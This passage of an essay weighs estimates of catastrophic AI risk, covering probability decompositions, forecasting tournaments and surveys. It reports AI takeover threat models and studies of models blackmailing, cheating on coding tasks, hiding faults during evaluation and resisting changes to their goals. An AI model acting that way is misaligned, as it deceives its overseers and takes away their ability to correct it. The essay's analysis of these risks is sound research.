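- **p₁** is the chance that transformative AI arrives within some chosen period. They define it as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than humans, without help.
- **p₂** is the chance that this AI, if it arrives, takes over. It then makes the most important decisions, and people can no longer interfere.
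- **p₃** is the chance that an AI that takes over is misaligned, with goals that conflict with people's long-run flourishing.
- **p₄** is the chance that an AI with good goals is not corrigible, meaning that it will not correct those goals if they later turn out to be flawed.

They combine these as

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

The first half of the formula covers an AI that takes over with bad goals, and the second half covers one that starts with good goals and goes wrong later. For example, an AI might run the economy well for decades, until doctors discover that emissions from its factories are slowly poisoning everyone. If it refuses to change its plans, people die even though its goals were once good.

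Someone who puts all four probabilities at 90% gets 0.729 + 0.073, or about an 80% chance of disaster. On these estimates, disaster is 99% likely once an AI has taken over, but there is a 19% chance that no such AI arrives or that people stay in control of it, so nearly all of the remaining 20% comes from p₁ and p₂. To reach 95%, each probability would have to be about 97.5%. To reach Yudkowsky's 99.5%, each would have to be about 99.75%.

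Yudkowsky and Soares's claim assumes that someone builds a superintelligence, so setting p₁ at 100% is fairer to them. With 90% for the other three, the result is 89%.

The formula leaves out misuse and accidents, so the total risk from AI could be higher. It also counts every takeover by a misaligned AI as a disaster, which makes the answer too high if some of these AIs would leave people with good lives.

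Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of the four probabilities, so they chose values that match the p(doom) figures of well-known people. Very different beliefs can lead to similar totals. Setting all four probabilities to 50% gives a p(doom) of 19%. A person who is sure that transformative AI will arrive, but gives it a 30% chance of taking over, a 30% chance of having bad goals if it does, and a 50% chance of resisting later correction, gets about 20%.

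Carlsmith used a similar method in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) and reached a much lower figure for the risk by 2070. He worked on existential risk at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. He estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Credence |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy | 65% |
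| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

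Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for each step gives about 5%. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and when he tried low and high values for each step, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%.

Carlsmith also wrote a three-step version, giving the steps probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. They are fairly close on whether people will be able to build such AI by 2070. They are furthest apart on whether misaligned systems would disempower humanity, where Soares's figure is almost five times Carlsmith's. One reader complained that So8res left out this question in the 2022 post and assumed that a rogue AI would defeat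 us.

### Does splitting a claim into steps lower the answer?

Soares thought even 77% was probably too low, partly because of a bias that Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, finds in estimates of this kind. Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination for president. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets gave him a 74% chance. Trump won the nomination.

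Yudkowsky thinks people who make such estimates tend to go wrong in three ways. They estimate the chance of each stage without assuming that all the earlier ones have happened, or they assume it but don't adjust their estimate enough. If Trump has passed four stages, he is probably more popular than Silver had thought, and so more likely to pass the fifth. People also treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. And they avoid extreme numbers, so adding more stages lowers the final estimate too much even if each stage is almost sure to happen. Six stages that each have a 95% chance give a combined chance of 74%, but a cautious person who says 80% for each will get 26%.

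Carlsmith lists much the same biases in his own report. He calls his figure a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises were false. For example, people might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. To see whether the number of steps had affected his answer, he tried the shorter version and versions framed around whether things would turn out well. All of them gave about the same result, but this is weak evidence that the number of steps didn't matter, because he had deliberately made the numbers agree.

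Readers who discussed Yudkowsky's post objected that multiplying probabilities is fine if each one properly assumes that the earlier steps have occurred. One quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters did this all the time. Carlsmith adds that someone who estimates the final answer directly can still overlook a step. Yudkowsky's criticism is a good reason to check each number, but it doesn't show that the true risk is 20% or 90% instead of 5%.

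People who expect disaster also argue that there are many routes to it. Three independent routes with a 30% chance each would give a total risk of 66%. But counting routes can mislead people. A person who thinks of ten vague routes and cautiously gives each a 20% chance will get a total of 89%, even if most of them are nearly impossible.

The routes are also less independent than they look. An AI might attack people with a new disease, cut off their electricity or persuade their leaders to start a war. All three methods require an AI that has a reason to attack and is capable enough to win. If there is a 30% chance that nobody will ever build such an AI, the risk of a successful attack cannot be higher than 70%, however many methods we list.

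Soares accepts a similar limit on his own argument. He says that however many items he adds to his list of things that must go right, the chance of survival cannot fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence.

### Doubt about the argument itself

There is a general way to allow for the chance of being wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, were studying very small risks, such as the risk that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. They pointed out that when a report puts a risk at one in a billion, it really gives the risk on the assumption that its argument is sound. The reader also has to consider what happens if it isn't:

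P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of disaster is one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report is seriously flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The possibility of a flaw alone adds a risk of one in a million, which is 1,000 times the report's estimate.

Ord and his colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers estimates that are extremely high. Suppose a sound argument for AI catastrophe would make it 99% likely, the risk would be 10% if the argument were unsound, and someone is 80% sure that it is sound. The total is

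0.99 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 = 81%

To reach 95%, this person would have to be about 96% sure that the argument is sound. The answer also depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be if the argument failed:

| Confidence that the argument is sound | Total if an unsound argument leaves a 10% risk | If it leaves 50% | If it leaves 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 81% | 89% | 97% |
| 90% | 90% | 94% | 98% |
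| 96% | 95% | 97% | 99% |

The last column is close to the view that Langosco described, in which most surprises would make matters worse. Someone who holds this view can defend near-certainty fairly easily, but they need a reason for the 90% that does not depend on the argument in doubt. For instance, if the argument is unsound because training gives AI systems predictable goals, they can't justify the 90% just by saying that most possible goals are deadly.

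It is hard to be 96% sure of a long argument about a machine nobody has built. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny given to papers in top journals. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many flawed papers are never retracted. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were slips in rounding or copying. Those researchers had data that could expose their mistakes, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares have no experiment on a superintelligence to test their argument.

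Carlsmith had two doubts about his own work. The future he described seemed to him "a very specific way things could go", and he thought such visions are usually wrong, often for reasons nobody had considered. He also noticed that most of the people he talked to about AI, including his friends and colleagues, already worried about it.

A second argument can reduce the doubt if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If a person is 80% sure of each of two independent arguments, the chance that both are unsound is 20% × 20% = 4%. The chance that at least one is sound is then 96%, the figure needed above. The four steps in Yudkowsky and Soares's case don't reduce doubt in this way, because they are parts of one argument, which fails if any step fails.

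Growiec and Prettner offer a separate reason to expect an AI takeover. Companies and armies that let AI make their decisions will be faster than rivals that wait for human approval, so people may hand over control without any AI trying to seize it. This makes p₂ more plausible, but it doesn't show that the AI's goals would be bad, so it is not an independent argument for the whole conclusion.

The same doubt limits claims that the risk is close to zero. Suppose a skeptic is 80% sure of an argument that the risk is one in a million, and would put the risk at 10% if the argument is wrong. The skeptic's overall estimate should then be about 2%, or 20,000 times the one-in-a-million figure. To get below 0.1%, the skeptic would need to be more than 99% sure of the argument. Yann LeCun's estimate of less than 0.01% would require being about 99.9% sure. A skeptic could reply that the risk would be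 far below 10% even if the argument failed, but would again need a separate reason for thinking so.

Doubt therefore changes the skeptic's position much more than the pessimist's. A pessimist whose estimate falls from 99% to 81% should still be very frightened, and has almost as much reason as before to want a ban. But if the skeptic's estimate rises from one in a million to 2%, the skeptic now sees the kind of risk for which Jones would spend a large part of the country's income.

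### Can anyone test the theory?

The estimates so far have come from reasoning, which Barnett and colleagues think is the main problem with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They founded the AI company Mechanize and have an interest in the dispute, since their critics say the company's work will help destroy the world. They say that a theory about how training shapes an AI's goals should also make testable predictions about current systems. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, nobody can find out that it is wrong until it is too late. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for proof that an unfriendly superintelligence exists.

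They compare Yudkowsky and Soares to someone suspicious of a coworker's homemade cookies. The cookies might be a kindness or part of a plot to poison the office, and both explanations fit what everyone can see. One could even say there are more bad reasons to share cookies than good ones. But without specific evidence of a plot, people are right to eat them.

But we trust the coworker because we know a lot about people, including how rarely they poison one another. We have no such record for superintelligences. *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* answers the charge with an invented company that pays early investors with money from later ones. Its spokesman points out that every investor has been paid so far. When a doubter cannot say whether the company will collapse within two years, the spokesman calls the doubter's theory unfalsifiable. The doubter is still right, because a fraud of this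 kind pays everyone on time until it runs out of new money.

The example shows that a theory can be correct without predicting anything unusual in the near future. However, people recognize this kind of fraud because they have seen it before, and an auditor can detect it by checking the accounts. The closest equivalent to an audit for AI would be reading a system's goals from its internal workings, which researchers can't yet do reliably.

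Some readers replied similarly below a repost of the essay by Barnett and colleagues. One argued that certain risks may not appear until systems are very capable, so it is silly to answer a logical argument about the future by saying that there is no evidence for it today. This is a fair reason to take the argument seriously, but a weaker reason to be nearly certain of disaster, because the longer people must rely on logic alone, the more their conclusion depends on having made no mistakes.

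Yudkowsky and Soares point to evidence from existing models. Their supplement lists six kinds of bad behavior, including an AI that resorted to blackmail, several that chose to let a person die in an invented scenario, and a model that regularly cheated on programming tasks. They say we should expect such behavior if AI systems have strange drives that only partly overlap with being helpful.

Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all six of these things. A chatbot that praises Hitler, a human antisemite, has picked up a human vice rather than an alien one. They add that such behavior is rare. One reader of the repost thought the word "alien" was a distraction, since a superintelligent human with selfish goals could also be a disaster. That seems right, because a cheating model is evidence that its makers did not get the goals they wanted, whether or not a human might have cheated too.

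A better objection to the list is that if misbehavior makes the theory more likely, good behavior must make it at least slightly less likely. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that polite answers are weak evidence, because a dangerous system would give them too. If a dangerous system passes a test 95% of the time and a safe one 99%, a pass lowers the odds of danger by only 4%. Millions of varied conversations are still more evidence than one, but how much more depends on whether a system that deceives people in one conversation would also do so in the next.

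Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, goes further and says that passing a test may itself be evidence of deception. This can be true even when passing also makes the system more likely to be safe. Suppose a new system has a 50% chance of being safe, a 25% chance of being openly dangerous and a 25% chance of being dangerous but good at hiding it. Openly dangerous systems always fail the test, and the others always pass. If the system passes, the chance that it is deceptive rises from 25% to 33%, and the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 67%. Repeating the same test won't raise the chance of safety any further, because that requires a test that catches some deceptive systems.

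### Evolution as a guide to training

The two sides also disagree about how well evolution predicts the results of AI training. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that natural selection gave humans desires that nobody could have foreseen, and that training will give AI such desires too. Barnett and colleagues reply that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which control its later desires only loosely because they hold very little information compared with a brain and none of what the animal learns during its life. By contrast, they say, training directly adjusts all the numbers that determine what an AI does.

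They think training is more like how a person learns. A child raised where everyone considers lending money at interest immoral will very probably come to think so too. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, had earlier criticized a related use of evolution to predict a sudden jump in AI's abilities. He pointed out that animals learn a great deal during their lives but lose all of it when they die, and evolution keeps only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits. AI training has no such bottleneck, so the history of human intelligence may be a poor guide to it.

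These differences make the comparison with evolution much weaker, but they don't settle whether people can choose an AI's goals. A company may be able to adjust every number in a system, but it does so to improve a score based on the system's behavior. Carlsmith makes this point without relying on evolution, arguing that developers search for a system that does well on something they can measure, and neither control nor understand its objectives directly.

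The child is an imperfect comparison too. Children are born with human brains that already incline them to care about what others think, yet some still learn to say the right things about moneylending while secretly charging interest. Carlsmith finds it plausible that training hard against any visible attempt to gain power would help a great deal. He put only a 40% probability on safe systems being much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive.

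### One try or many?

Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers will have just one chance to align the first AI that could kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues doubt that there will be a sharp line between systems too weak to resist us and systems too strong to stop. They point out that Microsoft is somewhere in the middle, since it would be hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world. If AI systems pass gradually through this middle stage, people will have time to notice problems and correct them, as OpenAI did between its early language model GPT-1 and GPT-5.

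The reply is that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system that could defeat humanity. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* gives the example of the Mars Observer, an $813 million space probe. It flew normally for 330 days, then lost contact with Earth three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapors had leaked past a valve during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted, so the months of normal flight had not tested the part that failed.

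The loss of the Mars probe shows that a careful team can fail on the first real attempt, but not that failure is nearly certain, because other probes have reached Mars. Engineers could also learn from the loss when they built the next probe, whereas they couldn't try again after a catastrophe caused by a superintelligence. That difference affects how bad a failure would be, but not how likely it is.

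Carlsmith looks more closely at the middle stage. He expects people to catch and contain many early failures, and points out that frightening accidents have changed policy before, as when the United States and other countries built far fewer reactors after several nuclear accidents. But he also lists ways correction could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from mistakes, or careful companies might lose customers to reckless ones. A misaligned system might also behave well long after its release, until it had a good enough chance of getting away with misbehaving.

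The argument that people will get only one try at preventing catastrophe assumes both that there will be a first moment of danger and that earlier failures will be too few, too mild or too different to teach people how to prevent the catastrophic one. The second assumption may well be true, but someone could reasonably be 60% sure of it rather than 99%.

### What AI systems have done so far

Barnett and colleagues expected the most plausible risks to resemble faults AI systems already had, such as flattery and cheating for a higher score. They said that people rarely, if ever, caught these systems plotting to kill everyone, and that companies had made them much more obedient by fixing one problem after another. Yudkowsky and Soares expected training to give systems goals their makers had not intended, while making most of the systems seem friendly. The supplement's list of bad behavior includes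 both flattery and cheating, so those cases fit either account.

Measured rates of cheating could narrow the disagreement a little. If one company's system cheated in 50% of test tasks and another's in 1%, the gap would favor Barnett and colleagues' view, because it would suggest that developers can greatly reduce visible cheating.

But a system that cheated on 1% of a million similar tasks would still cheat 10,000 times. The test also couldn't show whether the better system had lost its tendency to seek undeserved scores or had only learned what testers look for.

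In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner expect something more worrying, that an AI will resist changes to its goals because new goals would interfere with its current ones. They cite a 2024 study in which Greenblatt and colleagues saw such resistance in Anthropic's model Claude. Navaie cites the same study as evidence that a model may hide its faults during evaluation.

This finding fits part of what each side expected. A model that protects its goals is doing what Yudkowsky and Soares worry about in far more capable systems. The behavior is also harder to dismiss as bad behavior copied from people on the internet, because almost any goal gives a system some reason to protect it. But researchers noticed the resistance in a model that could not have defeated humanity, so it was the kind of early failure developers might learn from.

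Signs of resistance or deception in today's models support some of Carlsmith's six steps by making it more likely that people will build capable systems with unintended goals and use them anyway. But even if we were certain of his first four steps, including the trillion dollars of damage, which has not happened, his other two estimates would put the risk at 40% × 95% = 38%. Near-certainty would also require evidence that people could not stop such systems after seeing the damage, and bad behavior in a test doesn't provide it.

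Much of the evidence on both sides also needs checking. Navaie examined ten research papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication or outside audit of its main claim. Ten papers is a small sample, but even at the top of his margin of error, only 28% of such papers would cite one.

### Observations that would favor one side

Both sides expect chatbots to stay polite for another year, so seeing that happen should not change many minds. It would be more useful to learn whether the systems that cheat least in tests also cheat least when they have no reason to think anyone is checking. If cheating fell equally in both settings as systems became more capable, that would count against Yudkowsky and Soares. If it fell only in tests, Barnett and colleagues would have to be much less confident that problems can be fixed one at a time.

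Researchers could also test how predictable the results of training are. They might train several models on known data, record a prediction of how each will behave with much more power than it had in training, and then give it that power inside a closed simulation. A long run of correct predictions would undermine the claim that nobody can foresee an AI's goals, while frequent surprises would support it, especially if they became more common in stronger models.

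In another experiment, researchers could give some models a secret goal and ask investigators to identify which ones have it. If the investigators found nearly all of them, and continued to do so as models improved, passing an inspection would become much stronger evidence that a model is safe. If they did no better than chance, passing an inspection would be little reason to trust a model.

A quick, lasting correction after a serious accident would also be a small sign of the competence that Soares thinks is missing. But if a series of worse incidents with the same cause followed, that would suggest people were not learning. Barnett and colleagues could say now how many such incidents would make them favor stronger limits on AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares could say how many years without one would bring their estimate below 90%.

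## How well forecasters and past warnings have done

Someone who can't settle these arguments on their merits might reasonably ask who has been right before. Forecasters have made thousands of checkable predictions about AI and other subjects since 2022, and people have been warning of man-made disasters for much longer.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Karger and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, report that the 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, a 2023 report, participants first made forecasts alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Each group of superforecasters then merged with a group of experts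 for another debate, and everyone could revise their forecasts afterward. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

After months of argument, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, the figures were about 12% and 2%. Few people had changed their minds. Two people who consider each other equally sensible and well informed should move their estimates closer together when they learn that they disagree. But each group apparently had a reason to trust itself more. The superforecasters had their track records, and the experts knew more about the subject.

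The groups also differed in ways unrelated to skill. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that the subject attracts people who already fear AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the skeptical group gave 0.12%. Together they looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The answer to one of the best questions they found would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one. So the next few years may not bring people much closer, even if they agree on what to watch for.

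### How the early forecasts turned out

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with outcomes for the 38 tournament questions that had answers by September 2025. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities they gave to results that AI systems later achieved.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
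|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave the olympiad result almost four times the probability the superforecasters did. Multiplying the ratios for all four rows favors the experts by about 65 to one, but that greatly overstates the evidence because all four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. Together, they should count as little more than one question.

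The experts were no longer more accurate than the superforecasters on other subjects. Both groups expected clean energy technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. The experts had expected more change than the superforecasters in both AI and clean energy, but this made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

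Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than the simple rule of predicting no change. That rule does well when most questions are about unlikely events or slow trends. It is no help in forecasting extinction, because it would put the probability at zero until extinction happened.

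The institute also checked whether the people who forecast most accurately over the tournament's first three years were more or less worried about the long run than the rest. It found no significant link between accuracy and worry, either for AI or for the other dangers. This undermines the common argument that AI isn't worth worrying about because the best forecasters think the risk is tiny.

Forecasting skill could still matter for long-run questions despite this finding, because scores on 38 questions depend partly on luck, which makes any real relationship look weaker. Suppose a quarter of the variation in scores came from skill and the rest from luck. A true correlation of 0.2 between skill and worry would then appear as only 0.1, and a sample of 169 people is too small to distinguish that from zero. The result also doesn't favor the experts' 3% over the superforecasters' 0.38%, since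 neither forecast has been tested.

More of the questions will be settled in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### AI has kept beating the forecasts

Few people had used a language model when the tournament was held, which partly excuses its participants for underestimating AI progress. Forecasters have continued to underestimate it since. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI researchers somewhat less. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, expecting within six months what took between six and 18.

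Forecasters made their largest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers answered a survey about when AI would solve an open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. Their median answer was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

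Forecasters have responded to these surprises. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel repeatedly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters over three years. In its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, panelists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters who had answered the same question nine months earlier raised their average from 7.50 to 7.89, while the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. This cut the gap between the groups by about half. Events may have brought them closer together, which months of debate in 2022 had failed to do.

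Even these revised forecasts soon looked low. Panelists predicted the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, a test measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this to happen in 2050 if it happens at all. Forecasting what a panel will say is different from forecasting what will be true. The institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its first report on the panel, after a reader found an error in how it had presented a question of this type.

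Forecasts of AI's effects on society have a different record. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large change in economic output or employment by now. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that language models would become chatbots and then agents, and he came close on the size of the largest training runs, but his predictions about politics and culture mostly failed.

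Forecasting a catastrophe requires predicting how capable AI will become, which forecasters have underestimated, and how companies, governments and the AI systems themselves will behave, which no one has much of a record of predicting. People who gave a low risk only because they expected slow progress should now raise their estimates, though those who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control have less reason to.

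### The newest estimates

The panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, shows how much the estimates depend on the speed of AI progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability, under slow and rapid scenarios, that AI will directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds forecasts by four leading AI models and the experts' estimates with no scenario assumed.

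| Probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, no scenario assumed | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Median of four AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

Forecasters have often underestimated AI, so the rapid scenario may deserve more weight than the panelists gave it. It is still demanding, since it includes physical work as well as mathematics and programming. Even in that scenario, the median expert's estimate was 10%, far below Soares's 90% but well above the 1% at which Jones wanted to spend heavily. Panelists who doubted that AI would kill a tenth of humanity often expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first.

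Experts and superforecasters agreed much more about smaller harms. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. Panelists most often expected cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. If such an event happens, both groups see a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Using the experts' figures, the overall chance by then is about 16%.

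This is hard to reconcile with Noetel's survey of experts about the period from 2025 to 2030. They thought 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The risks aren't independent, but if they were, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. Noetel's list also includes gradual harms such as rising inequality, while the panel was forecasting a single event. Even so, the panel gave only about a 16% chance to an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. At least one of these groups is probably badly calibrated, and we may know which by 2031.

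The AI models' forecasts deserve some attention because models have become good at ordinary forecasting. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* put the best models about level with top human forecasters. But Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers don't yet know how this skill declines on less traditional questions. The four models in the table also disagree. For 2050, Opus 5 gave 1.5% and GPT-6 Astra gave 7.5%.

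In November 2026, the paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* extended the exercise to 241 models from 33 developers. The models' agreement is weak support for the 10% figure because they learned from much of the same text, including what people had written about p(doom).

Short-term success does not guarantee good forecasts of important events, even for humans. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were consistently biased in some highly consequential areas.

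### What surveys of AI researchers add

The figure people quote most often comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high numbers. A journalist could therefore accurately report that the typical researcher puts the risk at one in 20 or that researchers on average put it at about one in six.

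A survey's result can depend more on who chooses to answer than on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience of an event at Harvard University answered nearly the same question. Their average answer before the event was 50.5%. People who attend an event about AI risk are presumably more worried than most, and the survey of researchers may be skewed in the same way, though less so.

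Ignorance of AI safety may lower some experts' estimates of the risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about basic ideas in AI safety, and that those who knew least were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments might make people worry, or worried people might be more likely to learn them. A survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations, but researchers could do so by teaching the arguments to a random half of a group and comparing the two halves' estimates.

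Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also reports a different complaint: critics say that a preoccupation with speculative disasters distracts people from discrimination, privacy and labor rights. They may be right about priorities, but that doesn't affect whether the 5% estimate is too high.

Building AI also gives researchers little practice at predicting its effects on the world. The researchers who did not expect a major mathematical result until 2054 knew the field well.

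### Yudkowsky's earlier predictions

Yudkowsky has been making predictions about technology since the 1990s, and some of them have failed. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) collects examples to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's probabilities special weight.

The closest parallel is nanotechnology, which means building machines from individual atoms. In 1999 Yudkowsky thought it would probably arrive by 2010 and, by default, wipe out humanity. Two years later he expected his own small team to build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement creating such an AI after a deep insight. Hanson put more weight on computing power and data, which have turned out to be central.

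Yudkowsky was about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, and he has disowned his work from before 2003. Garfinkel acknowledges that he picked bad predictions and that a full review would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Garfinkel still thinks the nanotechnology case is informative, because both then and now Yudkowsky predicted near-certain doom, soon, from a technology that did not yet exist.

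One AI safety researcher replied below the post that people who never make a bold claim never have a mixed record. Yudkowsky had seen before almost anyone that advanced AI might be dangerous, and much of the field later moved toward his view. This critic agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident but wanted readers to correct for it instead of ignoring him. Suppose he is 90% sure of a claim and other researchers give it 10%. A reader could cut his figure to 45%, give it 30% of the weight and arrive at

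0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% ≈ 21%

This is twice what the other researchers believe. Another commenter objected that the exact probability can matter enormously. If AI is 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing extinction by a pandemic is worth only one ten-thousandth of what it would be if AI posed no such risk. If the probability is 50%, it is worth half.

The critic's advice works well for deciding which dangers to study, and Garfinkel's for deciding how likely they are. A few old mistakes by Yudkowsky are a good reason not to raise one's estimate of the risk just because he is so sure, but they don't refute the four-step argument, which should be judged on its merits.

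### Warnings that failed and warnings that people heeded

The biologist Paul Ehrlich made one of the best-known failed warnings of the last century. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Famines killed millions that decade, far fewer than he predicted. His warning can't be credited with the lower toll, because farmers in India and Pakistan were already planting high-yield wheat that breeders had spent years developing. Ehrlich had projected population growth and underestimated how quickly food production could rise.

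The warning about the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light, turned out differently. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. Manufacturers called this speculative. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer above Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to cut production of the gases. NASA scientists later simulated a world without that agreement and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065.

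The year-2000 bug is harder to judge. Many programs stored years as two digits, so they would confuse 2000 with 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and programmers found and fixed real faults. Some that they missed did harm. In Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them the wrong risk of having a baby with Down syndrome. Overall, though, very little went wrong when the day came, and many people concluded that the danger had been a myth.

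Ozone and the year-2000 bug show why a simple count of failed warnings can mislead. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings and half are correct. People act on 80 of them, chosen at random, and always prevent the harm. Disaster then follows only the 10 correct warnings that people ignored. The other 90 look like false alarms, though 40 of them were correct.

Italy and Russia prepared for the year 2000 computer bug much less thoroughly than the United States and had few serious problems, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. The comparison is imperfect because both countries relied less on computers and benefited from repairs that American companies had made to software sold worldwide.

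Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms more carefully for the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated something harmless, and judged only four to be false alarms. One was the 1976 campaign to vaccinate Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came. About 45 million people received the vaccine, and roughly one in 100,000 of them developed a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis.

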